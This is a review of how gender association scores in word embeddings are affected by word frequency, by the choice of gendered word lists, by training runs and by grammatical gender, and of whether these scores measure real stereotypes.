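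In *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022) used the same 16 gendered words with another set of GloVe vectors. Of the 100 most frequent words, 93 were closer to the men's words. The share fell to 77 per cent for the top 1,000, 65 per cent for the top 10,000 and 55 per cent for the top 100,000. They read this as direct evidence of a "masculine default", meaning that everyday language treats men as the norm. But the 100 most frequent English words are mostly words like "the", "of" and "and", which seem unlikely to carry gender stereotypes, and a frequency artefact would produce the same decline.

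Neither set of results shows whether frequency itself creates the association, because frequent words could really share more neighbouring words with men's words. Telling the two explanations apart requires a text in which words keep their frequencies but have no meaningful contexts.

### Shuffling Wikipedia

Valentini and colleagues made such a text by shuffling all the words of Wikipedia, about 1.7 billion. "He" still occurs 11.8 million times in the shuffled version, but its neighbours, like those of "she", are a random sample of the whole vocabulary. Any gender association that remains must come from frequency or chance. They made five shuffled copies, trained GloVe and skip-gram vectors on each, and averaged every word's five scores to reduce the effect of chance.

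Frequent words were still associated with men. In both GloVe and skip-gram, this association grew with frequency, and for words with at least about 10,000 occurrences it was large relative to the variation between words. Only about 5 per cent of the vocabulary is that common, but this includes many of the everyday words that researchers put in their lexicons. Rare words were associated with women in GloVe and slightly with men in skip-gram.

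This proves that the artefact exists, but doesn't show how much it contributes to scores in normal text. The effect sizes are averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Shuffling removes the real differences between words, and averaging five copies removes part of the random variation, so the standard deviation shrinks and the effect sizes grow. Frequency may also affect the embeddings more when there are no contexts to learn from.

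A companion study by Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, supports this last point. It found that the two directions along which skip-gram vectors vary most are closely related to frequency, and more so after shuffling. In shuffled text, common words all have roughly the same mix of neighbours, so training moves their vectors to the same region. Two common words therefore get a high cosine even though the text contains no relation between them. Rare words each have only a few neighbours, which differ by chance, so their vectors scatter.

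Valentini and colleagues found that similarity depended on word frequency in all 78 combinations of method and settings they used to train vectors on shuffled text. These included windows of two, five and ten words and different numbers of false pairs. No setting significantly changed how strongly cosines depended on frequency. Euclidean distances, which Bhatia and Bhatia used to follow personality traits through the twentieth century, also depended on frequency.

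### Counting instead of comparing vectors

Another solution is to do without vectors. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, propose a score based on pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur together than their separate frequencies predict. For a word x and the women's list A,

PMI(x, A) = log [P(x, A) / (P(x) × P(A))] = log [P(x|A) / P(x)]

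Here P(x|A) is the probability that a word near one of the women's words is x. Subtracting the same quantity for the men's list B cancels P(x), the word's own frequency, and leaves

PMI score(x) = log [P(x|A) / P(x|B)]

The frequencies of "he" and "she" also have little effect on the score. Suppose "calm" accounts for 300 of the one million words near women's words and 900 of the three million near men's words. It occurs near men's words three times as often, but both probabilities are .0003, so the score is log 1 = 0.

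The score is also easy to interpret. "Nurse" scored 1.316 in a 2014 copy of Wikipedia, and e^1.316 is 3.73, so "nurse" was 3.7 times as likely to occur near a women's word as near a men's word. A cosine difference of +.08 can't be interpreted this way.

Counts also show how much evidence there is. The 95 per cent confidence interval of the score is approximately

score ± 1.96 × √(1/n_A + 1/n_B)

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of times x occurs near women's and men's words. If both lists have equally many neighbours, counts of 3 and 1 give a ratio of 3, with an interval from 0.3 to 29. Counts of 3,000 and 1,000 also give a ratio of 3, but the interval runs from 2.8 to 3.2. However, the formula treats every occurrence as independent, so it understates the uncertainty if most of them come from one long novel.

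PMI scores correlated with the share of women in each occupation at .69, compared with .71 for both skip-gram and GloVe. For names used by both women and men, the correlations with the share of women among people with each name were .78 and .75. PMI, the simpler method, therefore reflects these shares about as well as word vectors do.

In the frequency test on Wikipedia, the PMI score showed no clear trend across frequency bands. It leaned slightly towards men in every band, both in the original text and after shuffling, so it isn't perfectly neutral either. For rare words, part of the lean may come from the logarithm. Counts near women's words are smaller, so they more often fall by chance to a small fraction of their expected value, which the logarithm turns into a large negative number.

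The main drawback of PMI is that its scores for rare words are noisy, because a rare word may occur near the gendered words only a few times. PMI also doesn't account for synonyms. If a novelist writes that women "sob" and "weep" but never that they "blubber", the vector for "blubber" can still end up close to women's words because it has similar neighbours to "sob", but there are no co-occurrences for PMI to count. Valentini and colleagues suggest adding synonyms and other forms of the words to the lists. Researchers also need the text or its table of counts to calculate PMI, and published vectors don't usually include either.

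### Making "he" rare

The shuffling test shows that frequency can create an association where the text contains none. To test its effect in normal text, Valentini and colleagues changed the frequency of one gendered word and measured how the scores changed. They randomly deleted Wikipedia sentences containing "he" until the word's occurrences fell from nearly 12 million to a million, then to 100,000 and then to 10,000. This removed only a few per cent of the occurrences of "she". The remaining uses of "he" were a random sample of the original ones, so its typical contexts stayed much the same.

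After each deletion, they trained new vectors and calculated scores with only two gendered words, "she" and "he". The words they scored came from the Glasgow Norms, a set of about 5,500 English words that people have rated for how feminine or masculine they are. They left out words with several meanings and words that the deletions had moved into another frequency band, which left 4,384 words.

The three training methods reacted differently:

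| Method | What happened to the scores as "he" became rarer |
|---|---|
| skip-gram | very common words moved towards "she", and the rest hardly changed |
| fastText | words in all frequency bands moved towards "she", until every band had a feminine average |
| GloVe | common words moved towards "she", and rare words moved towards "he" |

In GloVe, common words were more closely associated with whichever gendered word was more common, and rare words with the rarer one. When "he" was at its lowest frequency, "war" and "battle" scored as more feminine than "hostess", and "lioness" scored as more masculine than "wrestler". A list of the most feminine words in this corpus would therefore be a list of common words.

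The fastText result is less damaging for some purposes. If all words' scores shift in the same direction by a similar amount, the sign of a score means little, but a comparison between feminine and masculine traits can still be valid. In GloVe, a comparison between a common and a rare lexicon can be completely invalid.

The final step is much more extreme than anything in normal English. "He" starts out about three times as frequent as "she" and ends up more than 300 times rarer. The step at a million occurrences is more realistic, since it roughly reverses the original ratio. Deleting sentences also removes their other words, including many uses of "his" and many descriptions of men, so some of the change may reflect real differences in the text's content. But this can't easily explain why GloVe moved common and rare words in opposite directions.

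In *Double-Hard Debias*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) doubled the number of sentences containing "boy" and retrained GloVe. The length of the difference between the vectors for "boy" and "girl" changed by 5.8 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for "man" and "woman". The direction from "girl" to "boy" also shifted relative to the directions of other gendered pairs. Part of the 5.8 per cent may be random variation between training runs, and the 1.8 per cent change in the unaltered pair is a rough estimate of that variation.

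### A validated score with the wrong explanation

Researchers often defend a score by showing that it predicts something outside the text, but a study of racial prejudice shows how a frequency artefact can produce such a prediction. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) analysed 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. They trained word2vec vectors on a sample from all areas, then continued training separately on 500,000 tweets from each area. For each area, they used a WEAT to measure whether typically white names were relatively closer to pleasant words and typically Black names to unpleasant ones.

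They compared these scores with five measures of prejudice or segregation. The coefficients below show by how many standard deviations each measure changes when the WEAT score rises by one standard deviation:

| Measure | No controls | Standard controls | Name frequency controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| implicit bias (reaction-time test) | .23 | .22 | .06 |
| explicit bias (stated warmth) | .23 | .14 | .10 |
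| racial resentment | −.19 | −.10 | −.05 |
| opposition to affirmative action | −.23 | −.18 | −.08 |
| residential segregation | −.19 | −.12 | −.12 |

All the coefficients in the first two columns are statistically significant, but none is significant after controlling for a single variable, the share of Black names among all the names in the test. Many researchers would have considered the score valid based on the first two columns, because the standard controls include poverty, education, population and region.

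Van Loon and colleagues explain this by word frequency. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and training places rare words near other rare words. Where few Black people live, Black names are rare on Twitter, so their vectors are closer to the negative words even if nobody writes anything negative about Black people. The score then mostly measures how rare the names are. This also makes sense of the three puzzling negative coefficients. If the score measured prejudice, they would mean that areas with more racial resentment had less biased tweets.

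The claim that name frequency explains every correlation is slightly too strong. The coefficient for segregation falls only from −.19 to −.12, and it loses significance partly because the estimate becomes less certain. Name frequency is also closely related to the share of Black residents, so controlling for frequency could remove some real differences in how people write. But the study shows that a correlation with outside data can't rule out an artefact, because frequency can be related to that data too.

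The same can happen with gender. If "she" becomes more common relative to "he" over a century, the difference f − m in the simple model changes, and so do the scores of common words, even if the contexts of women's and men's words stay the same. A researcher who trains separate vectors for each decade could mistake this for a change in stereotypes. Employment figures may appear to confirm such a change, since texts may mention women more often in the decades when more women take paid jobs.

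### Matching, regression and resampling

The simplest remedy is to choose women's and men's words with similar frequencies. If both lists have the same average loading, f − m is zero and the lexicon's frequency no longer matters. Bailey and colleagues came close to this with 74 gendered words, whose frequency ranks didn't differ significantly between the women's and men's words.

The 16 words in the Wikipedia test are not well matched in frequency. The geometric mean, used so that "he" doesn't dominate, is about 870,000 for the men's words and 280,000 for the women's, a ratio of 3.1. Much of this difference comes from "hers", which occurs 5,706 times, while its counterpart "his" occurs 9.6 million times. Leaving out both reduces the ratio to about 1.3. Matching only the averages may not be enough, because a word's loading needn't rise in proportion to its frequency. Valentini and colleagues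 also point out that balancing all the words at once is difficult when the lists are long.

Researchers can match the lexicons by frequency instead, for example by pairing each fear word with an anger word of similar frequency. This brings α₁ − α₂ close to zero and works with published vectors, but it restricts the comparison to words that can be paired.

Regression on frequency keeps all the words. The researcher predicts each word's score from its frequency and analyses only what the prediction leaves unexplained. Guilbeault and Desikan used this method in 2026 to test their finding that abstract words lean towards men. Across 12 language models, the average correlation between masculine association and concreteness for individual words was −.085. Controlling for frequency left it almost unchanged at −.091. It was −.099 after they also controlled for seven other properties, such as word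 length, part of speech and the age at which people learn the word. They also sorted the words by frequency and split them into fifths, and the correlation was negative in each fifth. This check is useful because the artefact is not linear. In skip-gram, for example, it mainly affects very common words, which a linear regression could miss.

After regression, a score of zero means that a word is as feminine as other words of the same frequency, not that it is equally close to women's and men's words. Regression also doesn't help when the frequencies of the gendered words differ between texts, as in the Twitter study. In that case, the frequency of the gendered words must be a control variable, as van Loon and colleagues recommend.

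Resampling changes the text before training, so it can't be applied to published vectors. Researchers can delete sentences with "he" or duplicate documents with "she" until the two words are equally common. Balancing them in Wikipedia by deletion would remove about 70 per cent of the occurrences of "he", along with much other text. Duplication keeps all the text but gives the duplicated documents extra influence on the vectors of all other words.

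Correcting for word frequency is sometimes unnecessary because the bias it creates runs in the opposite direction to the result. Across nearly 20,000 words, Caliskan and colleagues found that common words tend to be more pleasant (a correlation of .23). If frequency pulls common words towards men, it should make pleasant words look masculine, but pleasant words leaned slightly towards women (.09). Frequency therefore probably doesn't explain that result, and may have weakened it.

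### Removing the frequency direction

Several methods try to remove frequency from the vectors by deleting the directions along which they vary the most, or reducing the influence of those directions, because they often reflect frequency. Plisiecki (2026) argues in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* that vectors for scientific measurement should be robust to word frequency, and that simple processing after training can often repair distortions in static embeddings. He considers contextual embeddings harder to use for measurement, partly because frequency and other non-semantic signals can dominate their geometry.

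It is hard to know what to remove from word vectors to correct for frequency. Wang and colleagues wanted to delete a frequency direction from GloVe vectors before removing gender bias. They tried removing each of the leading directions in turn and chose the second, because without it a clustering program was worst at separating masculine from feminine words. This choice is reasonable for reducing bias but circular for measuring it, because the deleted direction may also contain real gender associations.

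Whitening, which doesn't require choosing a direction, subtracts the average vector and then rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in all directions. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) tested it on seven models in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, running ten standard WEATs on each model before and after whitening. Whitening changed 22 of the 70 results from significant to non-significant or the reverse.

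Whitening hardly changed the link between gender and career or family in static vectors. The effect size fell from 1.89 to 1.81 in word2vec and from 1.72 to 1.63 in GloVe. But the links between men and maths and between men and science were no longer significant in word2vec. It isn't clear whether to believe the results from before or after whitening. Whitening clearly improved GloVe's agreement with people's similarity ratings for pairs of words, but word2vec's agreement fell slightly on one set of ratings and rose slightly on another.

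Eight of the 12 associations that lost significance came from the tests of race, which compare names. This would fit the Twitter study if the names differ in frequency, but Ono and colleagues did not test that. They aimed to correct the tendency of vectors to point in similar directions, which is related to frequency but not the same thing. A more direct test would be to whiten vectors trained on shuffled text and check whether common words still lean towards men. Ono and colleagues recommend reporting results with and without whitening.

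Standard whitening also counts every word in the vocabulary equally, however often it occurs. Just over half of the words in the Wikipedia vocabulary occur between 100 and about 316 times, so rare words dominate the calculation. *Zipfian Whitening* (Yokoi, 2024) instead weights each word by its actual frequency and reports better performance on language tasks. However, this method isn't designed to remove frequency information from the vectors. It gives informative rare words longer vectors, and Yokoi argues that some popular methods work well because their vectors encode frequency. Better task performance is therefore not evidence that a gender score is more accurate.

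### Are frequency differences a bias in their own right?

One could argue that the artefact reflects a real bias, because texts mention men more often when writers pay more attention to men. Caliskan and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which people judged a name to be more famous, or liked something more, after seeing it more often. A group that appears more often can also come to seem like the default. On this view, correcting for frequency removes part of the bias that researchers wanted to find.

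Valentini and colleagues agree that the imbalance is a kind of bias, but argue that it differs from bias in how texts portray women and men, and that word counts are enough to measure it. Their experiments support this distinction. The same surplus of "he" makes common words look masculine and rare words look feminine in GloVe, but has a different effect in skip-gram. A score that changes direction with the training method is a poor measure of how much attention writers pay to men.

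Some frequency differences come partly from grammar, not just from social causes. "Hers" is rare partly because English uses "his" in both "his book" and "the book is his", but splits the feminine forms into "her" and "hers". A score that depends on the difference in frequency between "his" and "hers" therefore partly measures a feature of English pronouns.

The reply is stronger when researchers are auditing a system that uses the vectors, because an artefact can affect the system's results as much as a stereotype can. They need the uncorrected score to find the problem and the corrected score to tell whether changing the contexts in the training text would solve it.

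## How much does the score depend on the chosen words and the training run?

A gender association score can depend on the kind of gendered words used as well as their frequency. "She" and "he", "mother" and "father", and "Mary" and "John" all stand for women and men, but they appear in different kinds of sentences, so they can give different scores even when their frequencies match. Rozado's results rarely reversed when he removed random words from his gender axes, but studies that replaced one kind of gendered word with another found much less agreement between results.

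### One gender pair at a time

Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, scored 320 professions in the Google News vectors with each of the ten word pairs used by Bolukbasi and colleagues. Only about a quarter of the professions leaned the same way, towards women or men, with all ten pairs. Switching from one pair to another changed a profession's score by more than .053, the standard deviation of scores across the vocabulary, in 69 per cent of cases on average. Many published lexicon scores are smaller than that.

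Two other formulas were no more consistent across word pairs than the usual cosine score. With RIPA, which uses unnormalised vectors, "surgeon" leaned towards men when the pair was she/he and towards women when it was woman/man. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement across the ten pairs with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was .45 for the cosine score, .42 for RIPA and .29 for a score based on a word's nearest neighbours.

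The score also depended on the form of the profession word. With she/he, "surgeon" had a masculine cosine score and "surgeons" a feminine one. Average agreement (kappa) was .46 between singular and plural forms and .29 between lower-case words and the same words in capitals.

They then tested the scores on 13 pairs of animal names with known genders, such as "hen" and "rooster", and on 58 words whose gender they took from psychology, based on the Bem Sex Role Inventory. The table shows kappa for the cosine score with six of the ten gendered word pairs. Its first column compares the signs of the professions' scores before and after capitalising the gendered words, for example from she/he to She/He.

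| Pair | Professions, after capitalising the pair | Bem traits | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| she/he | .65 | .35 | .54 |
| woman/man | .56 | .07 | .54 |
| mother/father | .40 | .45 | .23 |
| Mary/John | .32 | −.03 | .54 |
| gal/guy | .03 | .39 | .46 |
| female/male | .38 | .01 | .08 |

No pair did well on everything. Mother/father was best for traits but poor for animals, and woman/man was among the best for animals but close to chance for traits. Even in the best animal result, .54, only 20 of the 26 names had the right sign. This is partly a flaw in the test, because its male animals include "drone", "ram" and "buck", which have other common meanings, and "lion", which can refer to either sex.

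The trait test is also stricter than it looks because it uses only the sign of each score. Many of the feminine words in Bailey and colleagues' web vectors would count as errors, even though they scored as more feminine than the masculine words.

The angles between the axes explain much of the disagreement. The directions defined by the ten pairs have an average cosine of .5 with each other, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Two axes at that angle give a randomly oriented word the same sign two-thirds of the time. Averaging several pairs greatly reduces the disagreement. If all pairs were this similar, the axes from two separate lists of ten pairs would have a cosine of .91 and would give the same sign for about 86 per cent of such words. The results are therefore strong evidence against using a single pair, but weaker evidence against using a long list.

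### Is the homemaker analogy about gender?

Zhang and colleagues also argue that the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" comes from word similarity and not from gender bias. The answer is the word closest to

computer programmer − man + woman

The vectors for "man" and "woman" have a cosine of .77, compared with an average of .13 for random pairs of words. Subtracting "man" from "computer programmer" and adding "woman" therefore changes the vector only moderately, and the answer will be a word similar to "computer programmer". One such word is "homemaker", which has a cosine of .50 with "computer programmer".

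In one test, the analogy "man is to apple as woman is to ..." returned "apples", which has nothing to do with gender. Across 550 word pairs unrelated to gender, such as singulars and plurals, the man/woman analogy returned the second word of the pair in 22 per cent of cases. For singular-plural pairs, the figure was 76 per cent.

This shows that a pair of words produced by such an analogy need not differ in gender. But it doesn't show that gender played no part in the choice of "homemaker". If all vectors have length 1, the program ranks each candidate word w by

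cos(w, computer programmer) + [cos(w, woman) − cos(w, man)]

The part in brackets is the candidate's gender association score for one pair. Suppose "homemaker" has a gender score of +.15, and "web designer" has a similarity of .62 and a gender score of −.02 (all three figures invented). "Homemaker" then scores .65 in total and "web designer" .60, although "web designer" is more similar to "computer programmer". The gender score can therefore determine which word ranks first among those similar enough to be candidates.

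The formula contains no term for the gender score of "computer programmer", so the analogy is not evidence that the texts associate programmers with men, although it is usually read that way. "Homemaker" does lean strongly towards women in these vectors, but its position on the gender axis shows this more directly than the analogy does.

### Three kinds of consistency

A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated under slightly different conditions. In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) varied the random seed, the formula and the words. They trained skip-gram and GloVe vectors 32 times on each of three text collections, which were posts from a Reddit science forum, posts from a Reddit history forum, and Wikipedia articles. Between runs, they changed only the random seed, which sets the random choices made during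 training. They calculated scores with 23 gender pairs and three formulas: the cosine score, RIPA and the nearest-neighbour score.

The random seed used in training had the least effect on the score. Du and colleagues measured agreement between runs with the intraclass correlation, for which values below .5 count as poor and values between .75 and .9 as good. Most words and most gender pairs scored above .6. In the skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia, about one in 10,000 common words fell below .5, compared with one in 1,000 across the whole vocabulary. One training run is therefore usually enough for common words, but a list of rare words needs several.

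Agreement between formulas was mostly low by the same measure, even though their scores were highly correlated. The correlations were .92 for the cosine score and RIPA, .90 for the cosine and neighbour scores, and .84 for RIPA and the neighbour score. One possible reason is that differences in scale also lower the intraclass correlation. In the Google News vectors, the standard deviations of the three scores are .05, .24 and .43. With these spreads, even perfectly correlated scores would have an intraclass correlation of only .56 unless researchers first put them on the same scale. The formulas may therefore rank words fairly similarly by how feminine they are, but give different values for the strength of each association.

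Du and colleagues tested consistency between words with Cronbach's alpha, which psychologists use to check whether questionnaire items measure the same thing. Values above .7 usually count as acceptable. The 23 gender pairs mostly reached this level, as did most of the six eight-word lists for topics such as career, family and maths. The maths words were consistent in the science forum but much less so in the history forum. That list includes "addition" and "numbers", which historians probably use more often in phrases such as "in addition" and "large numbers" than to discuss arithmetic.

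The result for gender pairs seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found that pairs often disagree. But alpha rises with the number of items. If all pairs' scores vary equally, then

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of pairs and r is the average correlation between two of them. With 23 pairs, alpha reaches .7 when r is only .09. A long list can thus give a dependable average even though any two of its pairs hardly agree. Alpha also ignores constant differences. If "mother/father" gave every profession a score .05 higher than "she/he" did, many signs would change, but alpha would stay the same.

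Du and colleagues then used regression to find out which words have unreliable scores. Scores changed more between runs for rare words and for words with long vectors. The best predictor was how much the word's vector moved between runs, but that is nearly the same thing as the score changing. The training method accounted for 18 per cent of the variation in reliability between runs and 43 per cent of the variation in agreement between formulas. The corpus accounted for only 1 and 3 per cent, respectively. The study compared two training methods with default settings, including a window of five words for skip-gram and 15 for GloVe, so these figures don't show which method is better or why. Singular gender pairs, such as boy/girl, were more reliable between runs than plural pairs, such as boys/girls.

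All 32 runs used the same text, so the high agreement between them shows only that the random start had little effect on the scores. Another sample of posts from the same forum could still give different scores.

### Where word lists come from

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Some papers used several sources for their words. Seven of the 18 extracted words from a corpus, seven reused lists from earlier bias research, and six borrowed from psychology or other social sciences. Five chose words by hand, three adapted existing dictionaries, two asked online workers, and two used population data such as the American census. Antoniak and Mimno could not find the complete list for one paper, and for several others they could not tell which list belonged to which experiment.

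Antoniak and Mimno (2021) trained skip-gram vectors on Wikipedia articles, eleven weeks of the *New York Times*, and two sets of online book reviews. In one test, they used six published lists of words for women to compare how closely reviews of romances and reviews of history books and biographies associate women with unpleasant words. Some lists showed no significant difference between the genres, while others showed a much larger one. One list contained general words like "woman" and "she", another had words like "nun", "heroine" and "businesswoman", and a third had words like "nanny" and "socialite". Words like "nun" and "socialite" unsurprisingly appear in different contexts, but a reader who saw only the label "female" would not expect this difference.

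They measured how well two opposing lists separate with a score called coherence. After finding the direction that is supposed to distinguish the lists, they ranked the whole vocabulary along it and calculated

coherence = |mean rank of list 1 − mean rank of list 2|

rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In the Wikipedia vectors, a pair of lists with words like "sister" and "brother" scored .91. Another pair of female and male lists, with words like "countrywoman" and "countryman", scored only .38. Two lists of supposedly Black and white surnames scored .05, partly because both contained "Harris" and "Robinson". Similar lists also made it harder to find a single direction that accounts for the differences between them. In artificial lists of nouns with controlled frequencies, the correlation between the lists' similarity and the share of variation this direction explained was −.67.

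The order of the words matters for methods that use principal components. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the gender pairs, so that "he" might be paired with "daughter", no single component dominated any more. For social class pairs such as richest/poorest, shuffling instead increased the share of the variation that the first component accounted for. Order doesn't affect the gender association score or an axis based on averages, which is a practical reason to prefer them.

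A later reproduction, *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), confirmed most of these results.

### Common mistakes in making a list

Words with several senses are a common source of error. Garg and colleagues' list of personality adjectives includes "kind", "patient" and "retiring". Phrases such as "what kind of car" and "the patient recovered" affect the vectors for "kind" and "patient" just as descriptions of character do. If hospital reports mention more women than men as patients, patience will look feminine. Researchers can find such cases by reading a sample of sentences containing each word, or by checking its nearest neighbours.

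Names signal age, class and ethnicity as well as gender, and any of these can affect the score. "Lisa" and "Amy" suggest a particular generation of English-speaking women, so comparing them with men's names from another generation would partly measure age. Antoniak and Mimno cite a study in which names and pronouns produced different axes, some of which reflected age instead of gender. *A systematic review of bias detection methods for non-English word embeddings* (Puttick, Ikae and colleagues, 2025) describes a Spanish test of prejudice against migrants whose designers took the names from a study that let them control for social class. Without that control, the test could have measured attitudes to poverty.

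Some lexicons contain words that are gendered by definition. The 320 professions include "actress", "waitress", "housewife" and "salesman", and the list of personality adjectives includes "masculine" and "feminine". Antoniak and Mimno found "mom" and "mum" in a published lexicon for domestic work. If a researcher used that lexicon to test whether a text associates housework with women, part of the measured association would come from words that mean "mother". Including "cancer" in a list of unpleasant words is a less obvious problem, since some texts may mention it more often with one group than another for medical reasons.

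Removing such words is usually right, but they can first serve as a check on the method. If "waitress" doesn't come out as feminine, something is wrong with the vectors or the gendered words. Puttick and colleagues report an odd failure of this check, in which "husband" came out as feminine in every language tested, probably because people mention husbands mainly when they write about wives.

A word list made for one corpus can also fit another badly. Puttick and colleagues describe a study of older Chinese and Arabic texts which found that 50 professions on the usual English list would not have existed in the earlier periods. If a program drops missing words without warning, the same list can be reduced to different words in each corpus. Rare words stay in the list and add noise.

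Scores depend even more on the chosen words and the training run when the corpus is small, because a few topics can dominate it. In the vectors from the *New York Times*, the words at the masculine end of the gender axis included "pitching", "baseball" and "Syndergaard", the surname of a New York Mets pitcher. The articles came from April to June 2016, during the baseball season. Antoniak and Mimno used bootstrapping to measure how much such results depend on particular articles. For each corpus, they drew 20 random samples of documents, with some repeated and others left out, and trained new vectors on each sample. Bootstrapping can show that a score depends on one article, but not that the whole period was unusual, because every *New York Times* sample comes from the same eleven weeks.

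### Grammatical gender

In Spanish, German and many other languages, every noun has a gender, including nouns for things. German has two common words for anger, the feminine "die Wut" and the masculine "der Zorn". The words for fear ("Angst"), joy ("Freude") and grief ("Trauer") are feminine. A lexicon of German emotion nouns could therefore get a feminine score because of grammar, even if the texts describe women and men as equally emotional.

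*How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* (Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg, 2019) explains why nouns of the same grammatical gender end up with similar vectors. In languages such as Italian, articles, adjectives and some verb forms change to match the noun's gender. The Italian words "viaggio" (journey) and "gita" (trip) have similar meanings, but "long" is "lungo" with the first and "lunga" with the second. Feminine nouns therefore share neighbouring words with each other and with words for women, and training moves their vectors closer together.

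Grammatical gender affects the score as much as a strong stereotype does. On the Italian axis from "he" to "she", the feminine noun "zuppa" (soup) scored +.079 and the masculine noun "secolo" (century) −.073, with the sign reversed so that positive means feminine. In English vectors, "nurse" scored +.10 and "manager" −.06. Gonen and colleagues also compared pairs of inanimate nouns. In Italian, the average cosine was .442 for pairs of the same gender and .385 for pairs of different genders. The English translations had almost equal averages, .424 and .415.

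*Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (McCurdy and Serbetçi, 2020) compared the effects of grammatical gender and a gender stereotype, using film subtitles in four languages. In English and Dutch, WEAT linked men with career and women with family, with effect sizes of 1.6 and 1.0. In German and Spanish, this link was not significant, but men's words were closer to masculine objects and women's words to feminine objects, with effect sizes of 1.9. With only masculine nouns for career and family, the stereotype disappeared in both languages. Each corpus had fewer than three million words, so noise may partly explain the missing stereotype, but the grammatical effect was clear even in so little text.

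One remedy is to reduce words to their dictionary form before training, so that "lungo" and "lunga" become the same word. In the subtitles, this removed most of the grammatical effect. *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings* (2019) found that, in nine languages, the contexts of nouns for things no longer predicted the nouns' grammatical gender after this step. This suggests that the effect comes from matching word endings rather than from speakers describing feminine objects in more feminine ways. But the procedure can erase what researchers want to measure. McCurdy and Serbetçi changed "she" to "he" in the English text, which may be why the English stereotype also became weaker.

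Gonen and colleagues therefore changed only the neighbouring words and kept the nouns as they were. This removed 92 per cent of the excess gap between same-gender and different-gender pairs in Italian, relative to English, and all of it in German. Using dictionary forms for the neighbours alone removed only 12.5 per cent in Italian, because the software gave some masculine and feminine articles different dictionary forms. Deleting the gender axis from finished vectors, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had done in English, removed 17 per cent.

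Researchers who have to use published vectors need another solution. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, estimated a grammatical axis from about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns, then subtracted the part of the ordinary gender axis that ran along it. The two axes had a cosine of .389, so they overlapped but were far from identical. For occupations with two forms, they compared the strength of the forms:

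bias = | |score of masculine form| − |score of feminine form| |

If the Spanish words "doctor" and "doctora" scored −.08 and +.14 (invented numbers), the bias would be .06. It would be zero if each form leaned equally far towards its own gender, which is what grammar alone should produce. In the Spanish vectors, the feminine forms leaned further. Zhou and colleagues treat this as bias, but Spanish speakers also use masculine forms for people in general, which could bring those forms closer to neutral without reflecting any belief about who should be a doctor. The formula also ignores which form leaned further, so a stereotype and its opposite can get the same score.

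Puttick and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of languages other than English, 15 of which used some version of WEAT. Several translated the English lists directly, which can fail badly. In one Spanish version, nearly all the nouns for maths, science and the arts were feminine, so researchers replaced them with adjectives that have both forms, such as "científico" and "científica". Others compared men's words only with masculine forms and women's words only with feminine forms. Each cosine is then raised by a similar amount because the grammatical genders match, and subtraction removes most of this effect. The German "sie" means both "she" and "they", so several studies left pronouns out. The German test therefore lacks equivalents of some of the most frequent and least ambiguous gendered words in English.

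The problem persists in contextual embeddings. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (Xiao and Li, 2026) compares ways of finding the grammatical axis in Spanish and French language models, using almost 6,000 nouns for things in each language. Subtracting the average embedding of feminine nouns from that of masculine nouns worked best. Removing the resulting axis reduced the gap between masculine and feminine nouns by 93 per cent on average, compared with 44 per cent for the statistical method that Zhou and colleagues had used. Short, neutral sentences usually gave a cleaner axis than sentences from Wikipedia, where a noun's topic can add other gender associations.

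## Do the scores agree with what people believe and with facts about the world?

A score can be the same in every training run and with every reasonable word list and still measure something other than a stereotype. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the extent to which a measure captures what it is named after. A construct is something they can't observe directly, such as intelligence, which an IQ score measures imperfectly. Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *Undesirable Biases in NLP*, propose treating bias as a construct too, which a score may reflect well, badly or only in part. Researchers would then have to state their assumptions, and they couldn't assume that a score twice as high means twice as much bias. They wouldn't have to agree on one definition of bias first, since psychologists have made progress on intelligence without agreeing on how to define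 it.

Evidence for construct validity comes in several kinds:

| Kind of validity | Question | Example for gender |
|---|---|---|
| content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | A test of gender stereotypes that uses only occupations leaves out emotions, traits and appearance. |
| convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the same thing? | Adjectives that people consider typical of women should get feminine scores. |
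| discriminant | Is it unrelated to things it should not measure? | German nouns for emotions should not get feminine scores because of their grammatical gender. |
| predictive | Does it predict related things? | Scores for occupations should have some relation to who works in them. |

Validity also depends on what researchers use a score for. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that even if there is evidence that a score measures bias in a language model, the score may not be a valid measure of bias in society.

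### Occupations and names

Caliskan and colleagues compared scores for 50 occupations with the percentage of American workers in each occupation who were women in 2015. They also compared scores for names that both women and men have with the percentage of people with each name who were women in the 1990 census. With GloVe vectors, the correlation was .90 for occupations and .84 for names. They suggest that the correlation was slightly lower for names because the census was old.

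Their score was not the plain gender association score. They also divided by the spread of the word's own cosines:

s(w) = [mean cosine with women's words − mean cosine with men's words] / standard deviation of w's cosines with all the gendered words

In the earlier invented example, "gentle" had a plain score of +.08 and "brave" had −.06. Dividing by the spread gives +1.79 and −1.90, so "brave" now has the more extreme score. Like WEAT's effect size, this formula measures how cleanly the women's and men's words separate, not how far apart they are.

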